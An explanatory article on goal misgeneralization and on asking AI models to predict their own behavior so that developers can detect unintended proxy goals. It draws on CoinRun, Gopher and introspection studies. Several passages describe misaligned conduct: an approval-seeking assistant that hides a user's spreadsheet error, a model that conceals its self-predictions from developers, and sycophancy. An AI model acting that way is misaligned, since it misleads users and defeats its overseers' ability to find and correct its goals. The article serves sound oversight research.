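# Asking AI models to predict their own behavior instead of stating their goals

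## Proxy goals and why a model may not be able to name its own

Asking an AI model to predict its own behavior is a proposed way of finding out what goal it learned in training. Developers train a modern AI system by showing it examples, or by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more common, rather than by writing a goal into it. They hope the system will learn the goal they have in mind, called the intended goal. But a different goal, called a proxy goal, may lead to the same rewarded behavior throughout training. A system that has learned a proxy goal appears to work as intended until it reaches a situation where the two goals lead to different behavior.

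Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues a proxy goal in situations unlike those of its training. A language model might be wrong about which goal it has, even if it answers candidly when asked. A researcher can instead ask the model what it would choose in particular situations, check the answers against what it does, and infer the goal from the pattern.

### The coin at the end of the level

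The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and lava pits, and collects a single coin. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a numerical reward makes the successful ones more frequent. The agent practiced on 100,000 automatically generated levels. It was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right.

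Then they moved the coin to random spots that the agent could still reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned something closer to "get to the far right" than "get the coin".

Koch and colleagues plotted their rates without printing the numbers. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and reported exact figures. Over 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the trained agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. This is little evidence that the agent had partly learned the right goal, because a simple script that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.50%. A character heading right will often run into the coin on the way. The remaining 3.63 percentage points could come entirely from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive and not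 getting stuck. Consistent with that explanation, in one level the agent reached the far wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

Armstrong and colleagues wrote for a company promoting its own remedy, so they had some interest in the ordinary agent looking bad. Their scores also differ from those in the earlier graph, which used a different baseline. Still, they describe the same behavior that Koch and colleagues saw. Inferring a goal from behavior is risky because, as the 59% figure shows, an agent can do the intended thing more often than not without pursuing it at all.

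Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. As that share rose, the agents ran past the coin to the end of the level less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. Their recordings, published as *coinrun videos*, show the agent going for the coin wherever it lies, including parts of the level where it had never appeared in training. The recordings are a random selection and don't measure how often the agent does this, but the contrast with the original agent is clear. This modest change in training was enough because running to the wall no longer guaranteed the coin.

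That fix worked because the researchers already knew which two things to separate. Nobody has a list of the proxies for a system trained on a large part of the internet and then on thousands of kinds of tasks.

### Neither incompetence nor a bad reward

An agent that falls into the lava also fails to get the coin, but that is an ordinary failure for a machine-learning system in unfamiliar conditions. Koch and colleagues counted the two kinds of failure separately. If the agent died or got stuck, they recorded a failure of capability; if it missed the coin but reached the end safely, they recorded a failure of objective. They consider the second kind more dangerous. An incompetent system causes accidents, but a competent system with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to reach states its developers never wanted, so the danger grows with its skill.

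The reward was not at fault either. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, so an agent that ran past it scored badly, and anyone tracking the score would have seen that something was wrong. If the designers had instead rewarded distance traveled to the right, the same agent would have earned all the available reward, and the mistake would have been theirs. That would have been a misspecified reward, and exploiting one is often called specification gaming. Shah and colleagues base their account on the point that a correct specification does not guarantee a correct goal.

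They also extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learned program, and one of their examples is a language model. The researchers gave Gopher, a model DeepMind announced in 2021, a prompt with a few worked arithmetic problems in which letters stood for unknown values. Each example had two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before giving the result. When the researchers then gave Gopher an expression made only of numbers, it still asked, "What's 6?" The intended goal was to work out the expression and ask for whatever was missing, but Gopher behaved as though asking a question first were part of the job. Gopher is an old model, so this isn't a guide to how current models do arithmetic. The ambiguity is the same as in CoinRun, but here it came from a few examples that all shared an accidental feature, with no game, no reward during the task and no change to the model's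 internal settings.

### Why training leaves the goal open

In every CoinRun training level, going to the coin meant going to the right end, so the agent could not have distinguished the two goals however many of these levels it played. Koch and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inferring goals from behavior, where many different reward functions fit the same behavior. In their case, the agent is the one that cannot identify the reward.

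Including a few training levels that reveal the difference between the proxy goal and the true one may not stop an agent from learning the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. It calls a level non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy goal is also a best way of pursuing the true one, and distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount C. Suppose rewards are scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 in any level, and α is the share of distinguishing levels in training. An agent that pursues the proxy optimally everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training never finds the perfect agent, but stops within some tolerance ε of the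 best. If α is no larger than ε, training can therefore stop at the agent that pursues the proxy.

After training, distinguishing levels can make up most of what the agent meets. If their share is β, an agent of this kind can lose more than β times C on average. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the loss is at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterwards.

This result shows that training permits such an agent. It doesn't give the probability that training will produce one, which depends on what is easy to learn with the method used. Koch and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the true goal more often when the proxy is simpler, comes up more frequently, or is easier to predict. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow gem in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It chose the star almost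 every time, though nothing in its training had favored color over shape. If the developers had wanted an agent that collects gems, they would have seen no sign of a problem until a red gem appeared.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which an adversary chooses the training levels, looking for those where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin would then meet more and more levels with the coin in awkward places. In their experiments, this method resisted goal misgeneralization better than standard training, though not in every case. It also requires that developers can generate situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy and attach a reliable reward to them, which is much easier in a maze than in open-ended work with people.

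### Sincere and wrong

The CoinRun agent cannot talk, so none of these experiments directly tests what a misgeneralized model would say about itself. The argument that such a model might describe itself wrongly is an inference from how training works.

If the agent could talk and someone asked what it was trying to do, it might answer from its training. Thousands of episodes all ended at the coin and at the right-hand wall, so both goals would fit them equally well. Any words attached to those episodes would probably come from the developers, who called the task collecting the coin, so an agent that relied on those words would name the intended goal. A language model could also draw on the large amount of text about AI assistants, much of which describes what they are for and how their makers want them to behave. An answer based on that text would name the intended goal too.

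The model would be misaligned without knowing it. It would not be lying, so an interviewer looking only for deception would find none.

The agent may have access to more than its training record and some general reading, because whatever makes it run right is somewhere in its own trained network. Researchers disagree about whether language models can use such internal information when they talk about themselves. Even if they can, there may be no stored goal to find. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to a system whenever describing it as pursuing that goal helps predict its behavior, and they explicitly do not assume that the goal exists as a separate item inside the system. An agent with a strong habit of moving right has a goal in this sense, but it may hold nothing that corresponds to the sentence "I want to reach the wall". Such an agent might have a fair chance of correctly predicting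 which way it would go, but very little chance of explaining why.

### Ask for the goal, ask for a prediction, or run the model

Someone who wants to know what the talking agent has learned could ask it what it is trying to achieve. The answer is a direct report, which is a model's answer to a question about its goals or general tendencies. A direct report takes almost no effort to get, and if it were reliable it would cover every situation at once. But it is hard to check. "I want the coin" does not imply any one action that an observer could look for, and an agent that gets the coin 59% of the time could produce plenty of evidence for the claim.

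The interviewer could instead describe a level and ask, "The coin is on a ledge behind you, the way to the right is clear, and you have time to do either. Where do you go?" The model's answer is a self-prediction, a claim about what it would do in a specified situation, and anyone who can build the level can test it. This level is also a discriminating scenario, one in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different choices. If the coin were at the far right, the question wouldn't help tell the two goals apart, because both would lead to the same answer.

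Asking a model to predict its behavior does not automatically solve the earlier problem. An agent that wrongly believes it wants the coin may infer that it would turn back for the coin, and so mispredict what it will do at the ledge. Asking about a concrete case helps only if the model draws on something other than its general description of itself. Researchers can at least detect false predictions by comparing them with what the model does, and count them.

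The remaining option is to build the level and watch the agent instead of asking it. This settles what the agent does in that level, but not everything, as the coins collected by accident show. It also requires someone to construct the situation, and many of the situations that worry people are ones nobody can stage convincingly or would want to stage for real. If researchers could always observe the behavior, they would have little reason to ask about it. They hope that a model that predicts itself accurately where they can check will also do so where they cannot, but that assumption needs its own evidence. They also need a scoring method to infer a goal from a set of predicted choices.

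A model's self-predictions could expose a proxy goal that the model cannot name only if they meet three conditions. They must stay accurate in situations unlike those of training, where the proxy goal and the intended goal can lead to different choices. They must point to one goal rather than fit several. And they must be the model's real predictions, reported when asked. Researchers have measured parts of this in language models, sometimes with tendencies that they trained in on purpose. No published experiment appears to have tried self-prediction on a model whose goal misgeneralized unintentionally, so the answer for that case has to be inferred from the closest experiments.

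## How predicted choices are scored and turned into evidence about a goal

To infer a model's goal from its self-predictions, a developer has to measure their accuracy and then work out what they imply about the goal. The procedure below is pieced together from studies that measured self-prediction for other reasons.

The closest thing to a proposal is in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which suggests that developers could look for unintended objectives by asking a model how it would behave in fairly specific hypothetical cases or what its general goals are.

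### The procedure

1. List the candidate goals: the intended goal and any plausible proxies.
2. Write discriminating scenarios, and estimate how often a model with each goal would choose each option.
3. Describe each scenario to the model in a fresh conversation and ask what it would choose, or how often.
4. Run the model on the same scenarios, in separate conversations.
5. Score the predictions against what the model did.
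6. Ask observers to predict the same behavior, and score them in the same way.
7. Use the predictions, including those for scenarios nobody can run, to work out the odds of one goal against another.

Suppose a developer rewarded an assistant for solving users' problems, and in training users also liked the answers that solved their problems. The intended goal is to solve the user's problem, and the proxy is to win the user's approval. In a discriminating scenario, a user who is proud of a budget spreadsheet asks for help with its colors, but its totals count every refund twice. The assistant can praise the spreadsheet and fix the colors, or it can point out the error, which the user won't like hearing about.

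The hard part of writing such scenarios is estimating the choice rates, such as how often an approval-seeking assistant would keep quiet about the refunds. Developers could guess, or they could train a reference model to have each goal and measure its choices.

Another way to build scenarios is to change one detail of a prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models whether a particular edit would change their behavior, then made the edit and checked. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. To test for a goal the same way, the developer could keep the spreadsheet and its error and change only the user, from someone proud of the work to someone worried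 about mistakes. A problem-solver would mention the refunds to both users, while an approval-seeker might mention them only to the worried one.

The wording of the question matters too. If the developer pastes in the scenario and asks for the model's response, the model can ignore the word "suppose" and respond as usual instead of making a prediction. Binder and colleagues therefore asked about a property of the response, such as whether it would favor the more wealth-seeking option. They did not let the model write out any reasoning first. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models in how many out of 100 similar situations they would take a certain action. In some versions the model saw only a description of the situation, and in others it saw the exact test items. They also had models choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behavior. For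 these comparisons, they swapped the order of the options in half the runs, in case a model favored whichever came first.

In experiments by Binder and colleagues, models without special training refused to answer about half of the hypothetical questions about their own behavior. The researchers counted a refusal as a wrong prediction, because otherwise a model could raise its score by declining difficult questions. They dropped a scenario if the model gave no usable response when they actually ran it, since no prediction could have been correct.

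One run is often not enough to establish what a model does, because the same prompt can produce different responses. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each version of a prompt and measured how often the behavior occurred. They counted an edit as changing the behavior if that rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less. They excluded the cases in between, which is sensible because with 30 responses per version and a true rate near one half, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points.

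Researchers can also fool themselves by trying many wordings and reporting the best. Blandfort and Pawar chose their wordings on one set of conditions, froze them, and then scored the predictions once on another set.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the model's behavior. It means little unless we compare it with the score from always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. Always guessing "even" would score 80%, so they count a model that does no better as having failed.

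This test is stricter than a search for a goal requires. Suppose the assistant takes the approving option in 90 of 100 discriminating scenarios and predicts "approve" for all 100. It fails the test because its score of 90% only equals the baseline. Yet its predictions correctly show which way it leans, which is what the developers wanted to know, and the assistant had to supply that information itself, while the baseline takes it from the measured behavior. The failed test does show that the assistant cannot pick out the 10 exceptions.

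When a model predicts rates, Blandfort and Pawar use three other measures. Correlation, which runs from −1 to +1, shows how closely the predicted rates rise and fall with the measured ones across conditions (groups of similar scenarios). Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. Signed bias is the average predicted rate minus the average measured rate, so a negative value means the model understates its rates on average.

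The table gives invented rates at which the assistant takes the approving option in five kinds of request, with three invented sets of predictions.

| | Measured rate | Flat prediction | Low prediction | Reversed prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essay feedback | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Business plan | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Computer code | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Tax question | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
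| Medication question | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Correlation | | none (scored 0) | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Signed bias | | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

The flat prediction has the smallest error, but it doesn't show where the assistant is most likely to flatter people. The low prediction ranks the five requests perfectly but has the largest error. It would also mislead anyone looking for a goal, because it never gives the approving option a probability above one half, while the assistant takes that option most of the time in three of the five conditions. The reversed prediction has no bias, because its overestimates and underestimates cancel, but it ranks the requests in exactly the wrong order.

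Blandfort and Pawar's results contain a milder version of this disagreement. In one of their methods, a different model writes new scenarios from a description of the situation, and the researchers measure how the tested model behaves in them instead of asking it for predictions. These rates missed the true ones by 0.20 on average, compared with 0.23 when models saw the exact test items and predicted their own behavior. But their correlation with the true rates was lower, at +0.14 against +0.24. Which method is better depends on whether the developer needs to know how often a behavior happens or where it happens most.

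A low correlation may also result from noisy measurements. Suppose the measured rates in the table are the assistant's true long-run rates, and a researcher estimates each from only ten runs. The true rates have a variance of 0.020 across the five conditions, and sampling error adds about 0.022. Reliability, the share of the total variance that comes from true differences between conditions, is then 0.020/0.042, or 0.48. Even a perfect predictor could expect a correlation of only about 0.69, the square root of reliability. This ceiling rises to about 0.95 with 100 runs per condition. A correlation of 0.35 would be about half the ceiling with ten runs per condition and little more than a third of it with 100.

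Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each combination of model and test by simulating repeated measurements. They excluded combinations with a reliability below 0.5, which would rule out the ten-run experiment above. They also excluded nine combinations in which the model never misbehaved in the test conditions, because there was no order to predict. That makes sense for their purpose, but correlation is a poor score for a model that pursues one goal consistently. An assistant that always took the approving option would also be excluded, even though its behavior would be very clear evidence of the proxy.

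The last score is the model's margin over an observer. If the model is right 75% of the time and an observer 70%, the margin is 5 points. With 100 scenarios, luck could easily produce that gap, so researchers need more scenarios or a larger gap.

A model's predictions about itself also need to be compared with those of a well-informed observer. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict itself and a different model to predict the first, giving both the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked each model a generic-subject question, the same question but about "capable AI agents in general". They also tested how well other models' answers about themselves fitted that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaces a model's explanation of its answer with one written by a model from another family that gave the same answer,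 and compares how much each explanation helps a predictor.

A positive margin is evidence of a limited kind of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could produce this margin through self-simulation, by internally working out its response and reading off the property in question without representing anything about how it reached that response. That would be enough for predicting choices. If there is no margin, the developer could learn as much by asking the observer, and an observer whose knowledge comes from other AI systems will tend to miss a proxy that only this model has learned.

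### From predictions to odds

The numbers in this example are invented. The developers consider only two possible goals for the assistant, the proxy and the intended goal. In their discriminating scenarios, they expect a model with the proxy to choose the approving option 90% of the time and a model with the intended goal to choose it 10% of the time. The assistant's predictions were right 75% of the time in the scenarios the developers could run. They assume its predictions are equally accurate in new scenarios, whichever goal it has and whichever option it would choose.

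A model with the proxy predicts "approve" with probability 0.70. This is the sum of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, the probability that it predicts "approve" correctly, and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, the probability that it predicts "approve" when it would actually solve the problem. For a model with the intended goal, the same sum is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.30. Each prediction of "approve" therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the proxy by 0.70/0.30, or 7/3, and each prediction of "solve" multiplies them by 3/7.

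The developers ask about ten new scenarios, and the assistant predicts "approve" in seven. The three "solve" predictions cancel three of the "approve" predictions. The remaining four each favor the proxy by a factor of 7/3, for a combined factor of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. If the developers began by thinking the two goals equally likely, they should now give the proxy a probability of about 97%. If they began by thinking the proxy 20 times less likely than the intended goal, they should now give it about 60%.

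Ten predictions are much weaker evidence than ten observations. If the developers had run the scenarios and seen the assistant take the approving option in seven of the ten, the factor would have been 9^4, or 6,561 to 1. Still, 30 to 1 from ten questions would be impressive if the assumptions held.

### When the assumptions fail

If the assistant ignores its own tendencies and answers from a general picture of how AI systems behave, it would predict "approve" equally often whichever goal it had. Each answer would then multiply the odds by 1, so the developers would learn nothing about its goal even from a thousand answers.

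High accuracy would not reveal this problem. In these scenarios, a model with the intended goal that always predicted "solve" would be right 90% of the time. If a model with the proxy goal would also always predict "solve", that answer is not evidence of which goal a model has. The developers need to know that the predictions change when the behavior does. Binder and colleagues designed a check of this kind. They trained a model further to change its behavior, without giving it examples of predictions about the new behavior, and then tested whether its predictions had changed too.

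The assistant may also conceal what it expects to do. If it reports "solve" half the time when it would have predicted "approve", the chance of an "approve" answer falls from 0.70 to 0.35 under the proxy and from 0.30 to 0.15 under the intended goal. An "approve" answer still multiplies the odds by 7/3, but a "solve" answer now multiplies them by 0.65/0.85, or about 0.76, because some "solve" answers conceal a prediction of "approve". If the assistant answers "approve" in three scenarios out of ten, close to the number expected from a model with the proxy, the odds are (7/3)^3 × (0.65/0.85)^7, or about 2 to 1 in favor of the proxy.

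Developers who didn't know about the denials would do much worse, because they would apply the original factors to the same ten answers and get odds of 30 to 1 in favor of the intended goal.

That calculation assumes that denial is equally common under both goals. This may be optimistic, since a model whose goal is approval has a reason to give the more flattering answer about itself. If a model with the proxy denied half of its "approve" predictions and a model with the intended goal denied none, the developers would hear "approve" with probability 0.35 under the proxy and 0.30 under the intended goal. Three "approve" answers in ten would then leave the odds close to even.

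Correlated errors weaken all of these figures. Multiplying the factors treats each answer as a separate piece of evidence, but the assistant might get many scenarios wrong because of one mistaken belief about itself. A standard correction for clustered survey answers gives a rough estimate of how much evidence is lost. If any two answers have a correlation of 0.3 once the goal is fixed, ten answers carry about as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and evidence of 30 to 1 shrinks to about 2.5 to 1. Ten more questions about proud users and spreadsheets would barely help. Scenarios with different users, subjects and stakes would probably help more, because one mistaken belief is less likely to affect them all.

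Even a sound 30 to 1 compares only the two goals on the list, and some other goal might lead to the same choices.

### Prediction as a test of the developers

The same scores can measure how well people understand a model. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post published by the research organization GovAI in April 2024, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations". Someone runs an initial set of tests on a model, and the developers use the results to predict how it will do on a different set. If they can't predict those results, Chan argues, they probably can't predict what the model will do in the real world either.

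His main example imagines a regulator that must approve certain high-risk models before release. The regulator builds new tests based on the ones a developer submitted, with more varied inputs but the same category of task. It describes the new tests in detail to the developer, who works in a monitored setting and cannot run them. The developer predicts "yes" or "no" on whether the model will succeed at each task, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the predictions improve.

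Chan also suggests that, as a baseline, the developer should predict better than a control group that knows only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. This applies the margin over an observer to people. He adds that underestimating a dangerous capability may do more harm than overestimating it, but if the regulator penalizes underestimates more heavily, developers will have an incentive to overestimate everything. He suggests that the regulator could also grade the reasoning behind the predictions, or look for consistent overestimates across many tests.

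A developer could include self-predictions in such a test, although Chan does not discuss this. The developer would predict the held-out results once without the model's answers and once with them, and any improvement would measure what the answers added. Karvonen and colleagues use a similar comparison to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. They give one predictor only a conversation transcript and another both the transcript and the tool, then compare their scores.

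Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. A developer who doubts the first set of tests could run more tests without predicting the results. People might also be uniformly bad at these predictions, in which case testing each developer separately would reveal little about who understands their model. And a developer who predicts the held-out tests well may not be able to predict what the model will do when users put it in situations that neither set covered.

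## The case that models have special knowledge of their own behavior

The CoinRun agent's training record doesn't show which goal it learned, but its trained network still makes it run past the coin. People who believe that models have special knowledge of their own behavior start from this difference between the record and the network. A model computes its behavior from internal states that an outside observer doesn't see. If it can also use those states to answer questions, it could report an objective that can't be determined from its training data.

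Owain Evans, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Truthful AI, made this argument in a 2025 podcast interview with Filan. When a language model states that it has a certain goal, people usually assume it is repeating its training data or instructions. Evans wanted to know whether a model could also answer from information about its own internal state. His example was a model that has developed a goal of pleasing the user, even by saying things that aren't strictly true. The developers never intended this goal, and the training data may not fully determine it, because a model with a different architecture could generalize differently from the same examples. But the goal affects what the model does, and an honest model with access to information about the goal could tell people about it.

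Evans also co-wrote the paper by Binder and colleagues, whose experiments provide much of the evidence for this view. The paper cites the vindictive persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a real example of a disposition that a model's overseers did not intend and could not easily have inferred from its training data. Binder and colleagues also argue that a model may be better placed than outsiders to interpret its own internal states. Researchers have to work out what each state represents, but the model already combines these states to produce complicated behavior, so it probably has much of what it would need to decode them.

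That "probably" is an important qualification, because a model can use an internal state without being able to describe it. Only experiments can show whether a language model can use a state that drives its behavior to describe that behavior correctly.

### What would count as introspection

Binder and colleagues call this ability introspection, which they define more narrowly than most people would. By their definition, a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked, but a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

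A model that gives 6 as the second digit of 9 × 4 hasn't introspected, because almost any model can do the multiplication. GPT-4o's statement that it is GPT-4o probably isn't introspection either, since the name is likely to appear in its training data or its instructions. "I am bad at three-digit multiplication" is a less clear case. In an earlier version of the paper, Binder and colleagues point out that another model could reach the same conclusion if the training of the model making the statement included a lot of negative feedback on such problems. If it included none, the statement could be introspective.

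The definition does not specify how M1 arrives at the fact. It cannot be applied exactly, because no one can give GPT-4o everything that went into training Llama, Meta's family of models. Binder and colleagues instead gave the observer thousands of examples of M1's behavior and assumed that these would be about as useful as the full training data. They acknowledge that one observer's failure does not prove that no observer could have derived the fact.

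### Self-prediction against an outside observer

This kind of test needs behavior that differs between models. As Evans told Filan, every model gives the same answer to "What is one plus one?", so any model could predict any other without special knowledge. The researchers therefore asked for things with no right answer, such as the next item in an arbitrary list of countries, animals or digits. They also included sentences to complete, multiple-choice exam questions, and business decisions that set money against ethics.

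In one case, the model saw the countries Laos, Peru and Fiji, and had to name the next country. It answered "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to predict the second character of its response to that question, and the correct prediction was "o".

They trained each model on about 30,000 such examples from six datasets, then tested it on the same properties in six other datasets. For example, a model might practice predicting the second character of its Wikipedia completions, then have to predict the second character of the animals it would name.

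GPT-4o predicted 32.6% of the properties correctly before this training and 49.4% afterward. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 48.5%. Refusals counted as wrong, so some of this improvement must come from the models no longer refusing to answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the models learned about themselves.

Evans thinks the training mostly draws out an ability the models already had. A model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and then to produce answers that people like. Neither stage rewards it for checking its own internal states, so when someone asks what "you" would do, it may rely on descriptions of language models in its training data. A modest amount of practice could teach it to treat the question as one about itself. But 30,000 examples could also teach a new skill, and the scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

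The main comparison is between a model's predictions of its own behavior and another model's predictions of that behavior. After the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behavior, GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. When they swapped the roles, Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time.

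With the roles swapped, GPT-4o and Llama each did best on their own behavior, as did GPT-4. If GPT-4o had won only because it was the more capable predictor, it would have predicted Llama better than Llama did. If Llama were simply easier to predict, GPT-4o would have done better on Llama than on itself. The exception was GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, whose advantage over observers was only 0.8 percentage points.

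Llama still predicted its own behavior better than GPT-4o did when GPT-4o was given more examples to learn from. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on between 1,000 and 30,000 examples of Llama's behavior, and its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000, at 35.2%. (The paper doesn't explain why this is higher than the 31.8% in the main comparison, but Llama leads by more than 13 points with either figure.) The wording of the questions may also have put the observers at a disadvantage, because it asked what "you" would do when the right answer concerned a different model. Changing "you" to "another model" raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 only from 34.9% to 35.7%, while GPT-4 scored 48.6% on itself.

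An accuracy of less than 50% may understate how well a model knows its own behavior, according to Evans. If a model is almost equally likely to continue a sequence with 1 or with 2, a prediction based on the slightly less likely number is marked wrong, even though the model would often give that answer.

The averages also combine properties with very different scores. GPT-4o correctly predicted the third word of its response only 8.8% of the time, but it was right 92.3% of the time about whether its answer would be one of a given set of options. The property closest to a goal was whether its choice would match a described ethical stance, such as preferring short-term gains. GPT-4o scored 86.8% on this, but there were only two possible answers, and it had already scored 78.0% before training.

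### Predicting rates and changes

The training examples contained each model's most likely answer but not how likely it was. If the models could still predict how often they would give different answers, that information had to come from somewhere else. Binder and colleagues sampled 20 responses and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 new prompts. Suppose a model asked for the next animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it were perfectly calibrated, it would predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70% of the time, because "a" is the second character of both "cat" and "bat".

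For the second characters of animal names, Llama's average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Training to predict another model reduced it only to 21.3.

This is good evidence that the self-trained model used something beyond its examples, though the calibration was uneven. Llama improved less on other properties. In a separate breakdown of second-character predictions, GPT-4o's average gap was 22.1 points for its most likely behavior, 4.5 for the second most likely, and 3.8 for the third. Rare behaviors leave less room for error, so the smaller gaps are weaker evidence of good calibration.

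The test with changed behavior matters more to a developer looking for a proxy goal. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behavior, Binder and colleagues trained it further on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then picked new prompts on which GPT-4o's behavior had changed. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

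For ethical stance, the predictions matched the new behavior 76.0% of the time and the old behavior 24.0%. There were only two possible answers, and the behavior had switched from one to the other. This may be the most encouraging result for anyone hoping to find a model's goal by asking for predictions. Training changed what the model would choose, and its predictions shifted too, even though the training included no examples of the correct new predictions.

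However, the model may not have known how it would answer each question. If most of the changes went in one direction, such as away from making money, giving the same new prediction for every question would have scored well. That prediction would still show a developer which way the model now leans. Binder and colleagues call the result indirect evidence of introspection. They argue that the 1,000 examples don't fully determine how GPT-4o will behave on new prompts, and that another model trained on them would be unlikely to change in the same way.

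### How self-simulation would work

Binder and colleagues suggest self-simulation as the explanation for these results. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. Suppose someone asks for the second character of the model's response to "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount". Self-simulation would go as follows:

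1. The earlier layers process the sentence inside the question much as they would if it stood alone, and arrive at the continuation "Fuji".
2. Later layers apply the rest of the question to that result and pick out the second character.
3. The model writes "u", without ever having written "Fuji".

Evans considers it plausible that models have special knowledge of their own behavior, because a question asking a model to predict its response to a prompt contains the whole prompt. The model can therefore compute many of the same representations as when it answers the prompt. The model that predicts is also the same fixed network as the model that acts, whereas a person who predicts what they will do next week may have changed by then.

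This would explain why the observer did worse. GPT-4o can use its own layers to compute how it would finish the sentence, but to predict Llama it must have learned from examples how Llama behaves. It would also explain the calibration, if the earlier layers compute a range of likely continuations and not just one.

The explanation has a limit, because one pass through the layers normally produces one token. To find the third word of its response, the model would first have to work out the first word, then the second given the first, all before writing anything. Accuracy did fall steeply with position. GPT-4o predicted the first word correctly 61.6% of the time, the second 15.1% and the third 8.6%. Most models also failed to beat the baseline on properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a text, or whether a movie review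 would be positive.

These failures are what we would expect from self-simulation, but they are weak evidence for it. Later words are harder for anyone to guess, since they depend on all the words before them. Binder and colleagues also inferred the mechanism from the models' answers and did not look for it inside the networks.

The movie review is the most interesting of the failures. Evans pointed out to Filan that a model in some sense needs to have the verdict before it starts writing the review. If a model could report on its internal states in general, and not only work out its next word, it should be able to say whether the review would be positive. The failure is therefore evidence against the stronger form of this view, but weak evidence, because the researchers spent little time on long responses and Evans doesn't feel confident that the method can't work on those.

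The same uncertainty applies to the assistant with the budget spreadsheet. Its reply might open with the colors and mention the double-counted refunds only in the third paragraph, if at all. The model might be able to predict this if its network has already determined it when the reply begins, but a single pass through the layers won't be enough to predict it if it depends on how the reply develops or on pages of reasoning beforehand.

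Binder and colleagues did not let the model reason in writing before it made a prediction. Otherwise, a model asked to predict the second character of its answer could write "Lion" and read off the "i", which would be a less strict test of introspection. A developer who only wants correct predictions could allow written reasoning, but the prediction would then be more like an ordinary response to the scenario.

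### Sycophancy and the lack of transfer

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is close to the approval-seeking that Evans hoped a model might disclose. In the earlier version of their paper, Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would make them change their answers. After training, Llama predicted its own sycophantic behavior with 74.5% accuracy, against a baseline of 50%. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it with 76.5% accuracy.

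The behavior was therefore fairly predictable, but Llama had no advantage in predicting it. One possible reason is that models back down more often on questions they find hard, and another capable model can also judge which questions are hard. The version of the paper published in 2025 reports a weaker result, listing the "Are you sure?" effect among the properties on which most models failed to beat the baseline. In both versions, special access did not help models predict the behavior in these experiments that most resembles a proxy goal.

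The training also failed to carry over to most other kinds of self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues tested their trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. The models improved at predicting their own output tokens, a task very similar to what they were trained on, but did not improve consistently on the other tasks. They also did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves, deliberately underperforming, or hiding messages in text.

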